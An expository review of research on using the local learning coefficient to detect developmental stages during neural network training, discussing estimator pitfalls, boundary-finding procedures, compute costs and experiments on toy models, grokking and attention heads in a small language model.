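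Hitchcock and Hoogland's most worrying finding for triage comes from a small language model whose true coefficient is unknown. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler returned obviously invalid values, but plain SGLD could return plausible, inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning. They add that no theorem guarantees that these samplers converge in networks like these. The existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, which even deep linear networks violate. In their view, nobody has explained why local sampling works as well as it does.

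It is also hard to say what counts as "near the checkpoint". The definition takes the limit as the threshold shrinks, but a sampler always explores a region of finite size. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that anyone using the LLC has to choose that scale. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show how much the choice can matter. In Pythia 1B, SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull toward the checkpoint strong enough to preserve the predictions produced an estimate that reflected only the pull.

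They then confined the samples to weights that preserve the predictions, and measured the curvature in that region. As they increased $n\beta$, the estimated count of constrained directions kept growing instead of settling. The curvatures form a continuum, with no gap separating constrained directions from the rest. At that scale a researcher can still compare estimates made with identical settings, but the checkpoint may not have a single LLC.

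### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, but a model's loss is normally still falling in the middle of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which uses the estimator on agents trained by reward, likewise interprets it as an approximation to the true LLC near a local minimum. Hoogland and colleagues say that their checkpoints typically violate this condition. They find it surprising that the method works there, because the chains could keep moving toward lower loss. With a strong enough pull, they still got stable estimates throughout training. They speculate that the estimator may be measuring a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a local minimum, but they leave the question open.

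Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a plain slope. Let the loss near the checkpoint be exactly linear, with gradient $g$ and no curvature. The samples then center on a point downhill from the checkpoint, and in the notation used above the estimator returns

$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

This value is negative, which a true LLC can't be, and it depends on the strength of the pull, $\gamma$. Doubling $\gamma$ halves the error, which suggests why Hoogland and colleagues needed a strong pull. But $\gamma$ can't be raised indefinitely, because too strong a pull hides the geometry.

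Cai also trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Cai then computed the average rise in loss relative to three different baselines, using the same sampled weights each time.

| Loss subtracted | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the checkpoint, as in the standard estimator | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest loss along the sampled chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
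| Lowest loss along the chain from the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

The curve rises through training with the standard baseline and falls with the other two. This is a serious problem for a detector that relies on the curve's shape, because someone who applies the estimator to a new training run can't assume that even the curve's direction is reliable. The experiment doesn't show that Hoogland and colleagues' curves are wrong, since it covers one small architecture and didn't use the settings they had tuned for their transformers.

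The variance of the loss along the chain does not depend on the baseline, because subtracting a constant does not change a variance. However, random differences between batches add to the variance, and at epoch 40 they made up 77.5 percent of the total. After Cai corrected for this, the curve fell until about the middle of training and then rose again in all five networks, while the uncorrected variance kept falling. Even the corrected measure responds to a plain slope, and the late rise disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss. It is therefore hard to say whether the turn reflects a change in degeneracy.

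Triage does not strictly need a true LLC, but because the link to the free energy formula is so loose, the evidence for the detector comes mostly from what researchers find in the intervals it flags.

### From a curve to a list of boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries at plateaus of the LLC curve, including the tops and bottoms where it turns. The idea comes from the Bayesian picture, in which the posterior rests at one solution, moves, and rests at another. A plateau would be a rest, and the rise or fall between two plateaus would be the development worth interpreting. Their procedure is:

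1. Estimate the LLC at every available checkpoint.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the noisy estimates, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process.
3. Calculate the slope of this curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero.
5. Where the curve levels off without turning, the slope may never quite reach zero. In that case, mark the point where the slope is closest to zero, provided it is below a chosen tolerance.

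Once someone has fixed the settings, the procedure runs without further human judgment. Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of $\log t$ rather than $t$, and the tolerance. The sampler's settings also affect the result, because the curve depends on them.

Heavy smoothing can erase a short plateau, while light smoothing can leave noise that looks like extra boundaries. If a plateau falls entirely between two checkpoints, no later step can recover it.

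The effect of the logarithm is less obvious. Since

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t} = t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt},$$

a slope of exactly zero is zero on either scale, so true peaks and troughs of a given smooth curve stay where they are. The tolerance is another matter. An LLC that drifts upward by 0.001 per step has a log-time slope of 1 at step 1,000 and of 100 at step 100,000. Late in training, the curve must therefore be much flatter per step to count as a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues justify the logarithm on the ground that the LLC changes less as training goes on, which is reasonable, but it does build in an assumption about the pace of development.

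Boundaries at clear turning points are therefore more trustworthy than ones that depend on the tolerance. In the language model, late boundaries are also less reliable than early ones because the estimates become noisy towards the end of training. The procedure subdivided the last stage in three of five repeat runs with different random seeds, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from those subdivisions.

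Choosing the smoothing and the tolerance while looking at the curve is risky. A researcher who already knows when the induction heads formed could adjust both, without meaning to, until a boundary appears where they expect it. Fixing the settings on one run and applying them unchanged to another would be a fairer test. The same caution applies to curves of refined LLCs, which restrict the estimate to one component of the model or one kind of data.

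### Is the scan cheap?

The argument for triage holds only if scanning a run takes much less work than interpreting it. Hoogland and colleagues report up to 72 CPU-hours of LLC estimation per training run for the regression transformer, which is a lot for a model with only about 50,000 weights. At each checkpoint they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps, or 50,000 steps in all, while the training run lasted 500,000 steps. A sampling step takes roughly as much compute as a training step with the same batch size, so scanning ten checkpoints takes about as much compute as training the model.

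For the 3-million-weight language model, the scan took around 200 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Repeat runs with fewer chains took about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's specialized chip. The hardware differs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the computing time evidently depends on how much noise a researcher will accept.

Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute needed to estimate the local learning coefficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Computing the full Hessian scales worse, with the square of that number. Large models would still need a lot of compute. A model with a billion weights is 20,000 times larger than the regression transformer, and multiplying 72 CPU-hours by that factor gives 1.44 million. Starting from the language model instead gives about 67,000 GPU-hours, or fewer than 700 TPU-hours with the reduced number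 of chains. These extrapolations are crude because the models differ so much in size, and they assume that larger models don't need longer chains. Lau and colleagues did use longer chains for larger linear networks, with 10,000 steps for the smallest and 50,000 for those with 100,000 weights or more.

Estimating the local learning coefficient is less demanding in human effort than in computing. Each checkpoint can run unattended on a separate machine, whereas circuit analysis takes a researcher days. Even so, someone has to calibrate the sampler for each new model and inspect the chains for failures. Scanning fewer checkpoints is the easiest way to save computing time, but it makes the detector more likely to miss a short plateau and the boundary there.

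## Controlled experiments on tasks with known solutions

A detector is easiest to judge on small tasks where researchers already know some of the solutions a network might reach. Most of these experiments check whether the estimated LLC changes when the network moves from one solution to another, though Kangaslahti and colleagues tested a different detector, POLCA, on arithmetic.

A match is good evidence that the detector responds to real changes. It is weaker evidence that the detector is useful for triage, because a detector only helps there if it finds changes that the loss curve doesn't already show.

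### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions to store them in. Anthropic researchers introduced a toy model of it in 2022, in which a small network compresses several numbers into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Chen and colleagues studied the version with six inputs and two hidden dimensions,

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b),$$

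where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Only one input is nonzero at a time. Each of the six columns of $W$ is an arrow in the plane, giving the direction in which the network stores one input, so anyone can inspect a solution by drawing the arrows. Chen and colleagues proved that certain arrangements in which four, five or six arrows form a regular polygon are critical points of the loss, meaning points where its gradient is zero.

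The exact LLCs of some of these solutions are known. The pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. Counting the independent directions in weight space that change the loss, and halving the total, gives the same LLCs. The network has 18 weights, including the six biases in $b$. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and an LLC of 17/2. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives an LLC of 14/2.

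The free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different dataset sizes, the switch came between 600 and 700. This strongly supports the theory, but only as a theory of Bayesian learning.

For ordinary training they used 1,000 examples and started the network close to a square arrangement instead of at random, because this start sends it through high-loss solutions early on and makes transitions easier to observe. The loss then fell in steps, and the estimated LLC jumped up at each one, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The arrows were arranged differently before and after a step. In another 400 runs, which started from samples of the posterior, the plateaus in the loss again matched known solutions. The LLC estimates for the most degenerate solutions were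 negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, but the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

The LLC changed at the right moments, but so did the loss. Someone with only the loss curve would have picked out much the same checkpoints, so the experiment is better evidence about what a jump in the LLC means than about whether the LLC is needed to detect changes in training.

The switch from pentagon to hexagon is clear in the posterior but never appeared in the training runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be possible in training but very unlikely at any given step. The Bayesian theory is therefore of limited use for listing the transitions a detector should find.

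Even in this toy model, it can be hard to decide what counts as a transition. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 60 of these networks to test whether the time a transition takes depends on how much it lowers the free energy. Lakkapragada identified transitions by smoothing the loss curve and selecting segments that made up at least 10 percent of the total fall. The fitted line between the two quantities sloped upward with this rule, but downward with a cruder rule that did no smoothing. Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive, which seems right given that the detection rule can reverse the result.

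### Phases in an agent's behavior

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* labels transitions in a better way, because its labels depend on neither the loss nor the LLC. The agent is a convolutional network that controls a "mouse" on an 11-by-11 grid and gets a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random position in others. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, few enough to calculate the agent's regret exactly. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's expected reward.

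The agent's behavior tends to pass through a few recognizable phases:

- In phase 1 it moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2 it still heads for the top-left, but it now picks each move deterministically. In one version of this phase it also passes through the cheese if it can.
- In phase 3 it goes straight to the cheese.

A program assigns a checkpoint to a phase when the checkpoint's policy is close enough to the ideal behavior for that phase. The cutoff is 15 percent of the maximum possible distance.

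As the theory predicts, the estimated LLC rose sharply at the transitions while regret fell sharply, and later phases had higher LLCs. In phase 1, the estimate was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 runs with different random seeds.

In phase 3, the LLC drifted downward in every run, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. The weights were moving to a different representation of the same behavior. A researcher looking for new behavior would consider this a false alarm, but one studying internal structure might find it worth examining. The phase labels can't settle whether it was a false alarm because they describe only the agent's behavior, and only the kinds of behavior that the researchers had already recognized.

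### Five stages of in-context regression

Triage requires detecting changes before interpreting them, and Hoogland and colleagues came closer to that order. They divided the training of a small regression transformer into stages, placing the boundaries at plateaus in its local learning coefficient (LLC) curve, and then looked for changes in each stage.

Each training sequence has a hidden task, a vector $t$ of four numbers drawn at random. The model sees up to eight inputs $x$, each followed by an output $y = t\cdot x$ plus noise, and has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs. Since every sequence has a new $t$, the model can only infer it from those pairs. Without them, the best prediction is zero, because the tasks average out to zero. The best method that uses them is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate of $t$ slightly toward zero. Hoogland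 and colleagues therefore knew two of the solutions to expect, though they didn't know everything else that would happen during the 500,000 training steps.

| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Predictions shrink toward zero, the best answer without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | The model learns to use the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights near the output collapse to zero |
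| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change |

The collapse of the normalization weights is the most interesting of these findings, and few people would have thought to test for it. A normalization layer rescales a vector of activations and then multiplies each of its 64 entries by a learned weight. If one of those weights is zero, the next layer gets no input-dependent information from that entry, so many of the weights applied to it can vary without affecting the output. That should lower the LLC, and the estimated LLC did fall substantially during LR3 and LR4. The collapse happened without weight decay or dropout, two standard techniques that push networks toward simpler solutions.

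Hoogland and colleagues caution that their explanation only works if the weights become exactly zero, whereas real weights usually just become small. They also don't know whether the collapse accounts for the whole fall in the LLC, and they don't claim to have shown that either change causes the other.

#### What the boundaries add to the loss curve

The boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are already clear in the loss, so the LLC added only those at 126,000 and 320,000, which are real but modest additions. The boundary at 126,000 steps separates two parts of what looks like one long process of collapse. The one at 320,000 is close to where performance on unusually large inputs stops changing much.

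LR5 is harder to interpret. A stage is the interval between two boundaries, so the last stage may only be what was left of the run after the previous change finished. Or something may have happened during LR5 that the measurements missed. As LR5 shows, a researcher who uses stages for triage can study more than a third of a run closely and find nothing.

LR2 has the opposite problem, since much changed during it without producing a boundary. The model first improved on early pairs in the sequence while getting worse on later ones. Its ability to refine predictions late in the sequence levelled off at about 23,000 steps, but it kept getting better at learning from the first few pairs throughout training. Its response to extreme inputs also changed direction, which Hoogland and colleagues say may reveal additional substages in LR2 and LR3. Comparing only the checkpoints at 1,000 and 40,000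 steps would show that the model had learned to use context, but would miss the reversals in between.

#### Repeat runs and the Hessian

The same five stages appeared, with very little variation, in five training runs with different random seeds, so the boundaries are unlikely to be accidents of one run or of sampler noise. But an uninformative boundary can also be reproducible, and LR5 appeared in all five runs. The runs also used the same architecture and kind of data.

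Hoogland and colleagues also measured curvature using the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, but these revealed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together early in LR2, but at about 20,000 steps curvature began to fall while the LLC was still rising. Both fell early in LR3, and curvature began to rise again at about 120,000 steps.

The comparison favors the LLC partly because the Hessian was tested against boundaries defined using the LLC. A mismatch shows that the measures disagree, and deciding which one is wrong takes other evidence. The loss clearly shows two of the boundaries, so the Hessian must have missed at least one change that is visible without either measure. But the turn in curvature at 20,000 steps comes shortly before the model's late-sequence learning levels off, so it may reflect a change that the LLC boundaries miss, although nobody has tested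 this.

### A general solution that comes and goes

The boundary method works worst on structures that form and then disappear. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case where researchers can write down both the temporary solution and its replacement. They used a similar regression task, but drew the hidden tasks from a fixed list of $M$ vectors instead of generating a new vector each time, so a transformer can solve the problem in two ways.

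It can ignore the list and use ridge regression, which also works for new tasks. With the earlier inputs in a matrix $X$, the outputs in $Y$ and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the estimate of the task is

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

Or it can memorize the list and average the tasks on it, giving more weight to those that fit the context:

$$\hat t_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{m} e^{-r_m/2\sigma^2}\,t_m}{\sum_{m} e^{-r_m/2\sigma^2}}.$$

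Here $r_m$ is the total squared error that task $t_m$ makes on the earlier pairs.

Suppose tasks are single numbers, the list contains only 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.125. The model has seen one pair, $x=1$ and $y=2.6$. Memorization gives an estimate of almost exactly 3, because a task of 1 fits the pair badly. Ridge regression gives $2.6/1.125$, or about 2.31. Memorization is almost certainly closer if the task came from the list, but ridge regression is closer if it is a new task with the value 2.

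Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on task lists of different lengths. The finished models behaved like the memorizing solution when trained on up to 128 tasks, and like ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. Transformers trained on between 16 and 128 tasks first became more like ridge regression and got better at new tasks, then became less like it and got worse at them. With 128 tasks, performance on new tasks peaked at 14,700 steps out of 150,000. Testing only the finished model would not have shown that it had once generalized much better.

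#### Finding the switch with principal components

Carroll and colleagues made the switch visible with joint trajectory principal component analysis (PCA):

1. Give every checkpoint the same 512 sequences and record its 16 predictions on each, which makes 8,192 numbers per checkpoint.
2. Put the results for all checkpoints from all runs into one large table, with one row per checkpoint.
3. Find the directions in which the rows vary most, and plot each run as a path along the first two.

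The first direction mostly tracked the decrease in loss. The second matched the difference between ridge regression and memorization, even though the method needs no list of skills and had no information about either solution. On the plot, the intermediate runs bend toward ridge regression before moving to their final position.

The method is less convincing as a detector for a single new run. The second direction came from comparing 24 runs on different data, and most people have only one run. The two directions together explain only 27.5 percent of the variation. The curves also depended on checkpoint spacing. Logarithmic spacing gave similar results to the full set, but even spacing gave quite different ones.

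Applying PCA to a random walk produces smooth curves with clear turning points, even though nothing meaningful has happened. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that a turning point needs independent support. They trust theirs because it coincides with the turn in the loss on new tasks. But measuring that loss tests for a skill chosen in advance, so in this experiment the skill-agnostic method relied on hypothesis-driven probing to confirm its main finding.

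#### The part played by the LLC

In their main analysis, Carroll and colleagues estimated LLCs for fully trained models to test an explanation of why the general solution appears first. If ridge regression is simpler but slightly less accurate than memorization, the trade-off in the free energy formula would favor ridge regression early in training and memorization later. The estimates broadly fit this explanation. Among the runs that ended in memorization, the LLC increased with the number of tasks and passed the LLC of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary solution began to appear. Carroll and colleagues did not expect the LLC to level off above 32 tasks, as it did. They suggest that the transformers trained on more tasks may have approximated the memorizing solution only incompletely.

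This supports the explanation, but it doesn't test whether an LLC curve would have revealed the switch during training. The theory also predicts that ridge regression will always be replaced eventually, however long the list of tasks, but with 362 or more tasks it never was. Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open. The models may have lacked the capacity or needed more training, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning on this point.

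### When the LLC falls

In the toy model and the gridworld, the LLC rises at the important transitions. In other tasks the important change simplifies the network and the LLC falls, so a detector that responded only to increases would miss it.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Callum McDougall had already explained how such a model sorts. At each point in the output, a head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copies it.

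Urdshals and Urdshals describe three stages in their standard model. In roughly the first hundred steps, the loss falls steeply and the LLC rises as the model learns to sort. In the second stage, both flatten while the two heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. In the third, each head takes separate ranges and the LLC falls. The LLC also falls without weight decay, so the drop isn't just an effect of penalizing large weights.

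Urdshals and Urdshals defined these stages using the LLC together with the loss, pictures of what each head copies, and the circuit rank, which measures how many independent directions the heads' matrices use. They place the start of the third stage where the circuit rank begins to drop. Computing the circuit rank requires knowing which matrices matter, so the stages depend on knowledge of the mechanism. The change from a flat LLC to a falling one suggests that the LLC alone might have been enough here, but the experiment doesn't test that. The loss on ordinary lists also falls in the third stage.

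The same study has an example of a change with no obvious boundary. When the numbers in the training lists were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7, one head gradually covered fewer numbers before it switched to suppressing the other head's copying. A researcher could easily compare the start and end of that process, but any single training step chosen to mark the change would be somewhat arbitrary.

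#### Grokking

Grokking is harder to detect from the training curves, because the network gets its training examples right long before it succeeds on new ones. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 53, so that 50 + 10 gives 7. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC using only the training data.

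On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out examples rose sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed during this time, so the LLC provided information that training accuracy didn't. This makes the experiment better evidence of the detector's usefulness than the toy model of superposition. Measuring accuracy on held-out examples would show the same transition with much less computation, but only for someone who had the right examples to test.

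Cullen and colleagues also report that the LLC peaked before the network generalized. This gives less warning than the timing of the peak suggests, because an observer can only recognize a peak once the curve has started to fall. The main plot averages over 100 runs, and an average can have a clear peak even if the curves for individual runs are hard to read. Measuring how much warning the LLC gives would require a test on single runs, with the rule for recognizing a peak fixed beforehand.

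The Hessian did much better here than in the regression transformer. Its trace closely followed the LLC, including its peak, until grokking was over. After that, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. The trace would have worked about as well as the LLC for someone who only wanted to find the transition.

The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking comes from experiments, and the theory behind the fall is less settled. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of networks that add numbers modulo $p$ using $K$ hidden units. For a memorizing solution, with the first layer treated as frozen, the LLC is at most $pK/2$. For a typical generalizing solution, which has learned useful features, it is $K(3p-1)/2$. With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, as in the main experiment, the formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing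 one, so the LLC should rise rather than fall. One reason for the mismatch is that the first formula doesn't count the weights in the frozen layer. The order could also reverse if the final network effectively used about a third of its hidden units or fewer, and Cullen and colleagues allow for solutions that use fewer units than the network has.

These results don't show how often the LLC would peak in a run where grokking never happens. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same addition task, and only 168 grokked. But the study estimated the LLC only for those 168, once before the transition and once after. The other 332 runs would have made a natural control group, because any peak in their LLC curves would have been a false alarm for grokking.

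## From detected stages to a new circuit in a small language model

In most of the experiments on small tasks, researchers could write down at least one solution before training began. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, so a language model is a harder and more realistic test. The fullest example comes from two papers about the same small model. Hoogland and colleagues divided its training into stages and worked out what happened in most of them. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) then estimated the LLC for individual attention heads and found a circuit that nobody had described before.

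### The model and its five stages

The model is an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. Hoogland and colleagues chose it because earlier researchers had already found induction circuits in similar models. It has 3.36 million weights and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, so the tokenizer splits many common words into pieces. Training lasted 50,000 steps and covered about 5 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 10 steps. Plateaus in the LLC curve divided the run into five stages, LM1 to LM5.

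| Stage | Steps | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | How close predictions are to the statistics of token pairs | Closest near the end of the stage |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Loss on common three- and four-token sequences, and loss without positional information | The model improves on common sequences and starts to rely on position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | How much each head attends to the previous token | A rise in the two first-layer heads that later belong to the induction circuit |
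| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Prefix-matching and in-context learning scores | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The same measurements | No significant change |

In LM1 the model learns bigrams, or which token tends to follow which. The bigram score for a current token $t$ is

$$B=-\sum_{t'} q(t'\mid t)\,\log p(t'),$$

where $q(t'\mid t)$ is how often $t'$ follows $t$ in the training data and $p(t')$ is the probability the model gives to $t'$. The score is lowest when the model predicts from the current token alone and does so perfectly. Near step 900 it came within 0.3 nats of that minimum.

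To distinguish learning common sequences from general improvement during LM2, Hoogland and colleagues took 1,000 common sequences of $n$ tokens and measured the loss on the last token of each. They divided the loss at position $n$ of ordinary text by the loss on these sequences. This ratio stays the same if the model improves equally on everything, but it rose sharply during LM2 for three- and four-token sequences. Because the vocabulary is small, many of these sequences are single words split into pieces, such as "S/up/reme" and "L/in/ux".

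The model also began to use its positional embedding, the learned vectors that mark each token's position. Setting these vectors to zero barely affected performance before step 900 but hurt it afterwards. This makes sense because the model needs only the current token to predict from a bigram, but to complete a three-token sequence it also needs to know which token came just before the current one.

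The induction circuit then formed across LM3 and LM4, but it began developing in LM2. During that stage, the heads that would become previous-token heads began writing to directions that the future induction heads read from, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Taking the boundary at step 6,500 as the start of the circuit would therefore date it too late.

### Validation more than discovery

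Most of these measurements came from earlier work on induction circuits. The prefix-matching and in-context learning scores are from Olsson and colleagues, who had also found that models with no attention layers learn bigrams and that one-layer models learn somewhat longer patterns. This made it reasonable to guess that a two-layer model would pass through similar steps. So the study mainly shows that already known events fall into the intervals marked by the LLC, and it adds much less to our knowledge of what a network learns.

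The detector also didn't save any interpretive work here, because Hoogland and colleagues tracked their measurements throughout training, not just around the boundaries. Training the model took only about 6 hours on an A100, while the LLC scan took about 200.

Validation is still useful, and the match at step 900 is good because the bigram score reaches its lowest point close to the boundary. The matches for whole stages are weaker evidence. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes that coincided with the stages, and anyone who takes enough measurements will find a change in almost any long stretch of early training. Comparing these matches with those for randomly placed boundaries would help show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

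A one-layer model provides a partial check. At step 900, it also reached its minimum bigram score and started to use positional information. This was again a stage boundary, but the second rather than the first, because the model's LLC had already peaked at about step 400 and then dropped. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate the drop, and the additional boundary remains unexplained.

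They also suspect that the small vocabulary made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent. Each pair of tokens would be rarer in a model with a vocabulary of ordinary size, so this boundary might be less clear.

LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five training runs, each with a different random seed. The shape of the LLC curve repeated, but this doesn't establish that the same structures formed in the same stages each time.

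The published version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), has a more cautious title than the earlier version, whose title used the word "drives" for degeneracy's effect on development. The published abstract describes the evidence for a link between the two as "suggestive", which is fairer than "drives".

### The stage in which the LLC fell

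LM3 was the exception to this pattern of familiar findings. It lasted only 2,000 steps, 4 percent of the run, and the LLC fell during it. The rise in previous-token attention doesn't obviously explain the fall, because a new structure would more naturally make the model more complex. Hoogland and colleagues suggested that the fall might be related to interaction between heads, and said the stage would be interesting to study with mechanistic interpretability. The LLC also fell in the list-sorting transformers when two heads divided the work between them.

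This is how triage should work, but the flag was less stable than it appeared from the five repeat runs. Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way and report that LM3 is missing in some runs.

The stage also depended on how Wang and colleagues made the estimate. When they estimated the original model's LLC on other kinds of text, the fall flattened out on many of them, including children's stories and several human languages. On others it ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000, instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They think a small change in the sampler's settings is a more likely cause than the text. If they are right, that change moved the start of the stage by about 1,000 steps, half the stage's original length.

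In every run, individual heads that predict common sequences began to lose complexity after LM2, even when the LLC of the whole model did not fall. Opposite changes in different parts of a model can cancel out in the total, so Wang and colleagues measured the parts separately.

### Measuring one component or one kind of text

The weight-refined LLC covers only one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, which may differ from the training text. The two refinements can be combined.

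Let $v$ be the weights of the chosen component and $u$ all the others. Hold $u$ fixed at its value in the checkpoint, and let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings of $v$ for which the loss on the chosen data stays within $\epsilon$ of its value at the checkpoint. The refined LLC is

$$\lambda(w^*;V,q')=-\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)},$$

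where $V$ is the space of settings for the component and $q'$ is the chosen data distribution. If halving the permitted increase in loss divides the volume by 8, the refined LLC is 3. Choosing all the weights and the training data gives back the ordinary LLC.

The estimator needs only two changes. At each sampling step, it updates just the weights in $v$ and draws its batches from the chosen data.

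Refined LLCs for different components don't add up to the LLC of the whole model. In the earlier example, the loss $(u+v)^2$ has an LLC of 1/2. If $u$ and $v$ belong to different components, fixing $u$ at zero leaves the loss $v^2$, so the component containing $v$ also has an LLC of 1/2. The same argument applies to $u$, so the two refined LLCs sum to 1. A head's refined LLC therefore measures how tightly the loss constrains that head while every other head stays fixed, not the head's share of the model's total complexity.

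The refined LLC also depends on the data. A head that matters only for computer code would have a refined LLC of zero on text without code, since changing its weights would not affect the loss there.

Wang and colleagues claim only that their estimates probably rank heads in the right order, not that they are accurate in absolute terms. To get these estimates, they ran four chains of 200 sampling steps for each head, or 12,800 steps for all 16 heads at one checkpoint. At that rate, measuring every head at four checkpoints on one kind of text takes about as much compute as training the model.

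### Heads with different histories

To see whether the curves meant anything, Wang and colleagues first had to work out what each head does. They replaced a head's output with its average value, a method called mean ablation, and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most in a sample of 100,000 texts. A program then sorted these predictions by pattern, and the researchers inspected the results by hand.

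They found two previous-token heads, two induction heads, and one head that attends almost entirely to the current token. They call the other eleven multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "keep ... safe" or "years ago". Some of these heads specialize in opening and closing marks, such as brackets and quotation marks, or in pairs like "neither ... nor".

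The heads' weight-refined LLC curves started out similar and diverged during training, but heads of the same type ended up with curves of similar shape. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves using K-means, an algorithm that puts similar items in the same cluster. With three clusters in the first layer and two in the second, the groups matched the types exactly. With four clusters in the second layer, K-means grouped together the two heads that specialize in matching pairs such as brackets, although it was given no information about brackets.

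Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves, so the result is a little less automatic than it sounds. For the first layer, three standard measures of cluster quality gave their best scores at two, four and five clusters, and none at the three that match the types. Wang and colleagues reasonably say that these measures are unreliable with only eight curves per layer, but that leaves no independent way to choose the number. Two of the four clustering algorithms they tried also grouped the heads differently when set to produce three clusters.

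Their test on other runs is more convincing. They assigned the heads of the three new models to the clusters from the original run. In the second layer, this separated the induction heads from the rest in all three models. But in the first layer, it confused a previous-token head with a current-token head in one model and failed to separate the current-token head in another.

Multigram heads that had memorized more sequences had higher refined LLCs at the end of training. The number of memorized sequences accounted for 78 percent of the variation in LLC among these heads in the first layer and 81 percent in the second. Induction heads and the main bracket-matching head, which follow simple rules, had low LLCs. These results fit the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a head, although each comparison includes very few heads.

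### Two induction heads on computer code

Changing the data can show what a head is for. Code contains many induction patterns because it repeats variable names and syntax, but it has fewer of the set phrases found in ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher refined LLCs on code than on general text, and that multigram heads would have lower ones.

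Wang and colleagues had not predicted that the two induction heads would differ. The heads had nearly the same refined LLC on general text at the end of training, but one had a much higher value on code. When the researchers read the predictions that depended on each head, they found that the one with the higher value was more involved in repeating punctuation and special characters.

The two heads' code curves also peaked at different times, one several thousand steps before the other. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head in turn, so that only the other could contribute to in-context learning. Each head's contribution appeared at about the time its curve peaked. A curve for the whole model had shown the formation of induction heads as a single stage, but the refined curves divided it into two events.

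The same comparison worked on Pythia 70M, a larger model that also has blocks other than attention. The difference between refined LLCs on code and on general text picked out the only previous-token head in one layer and a group of induction heads in the next, with one exception. As in the first study of the small model, this recovered a circuit that researchers already knew how to find.

### A shift between the two layers

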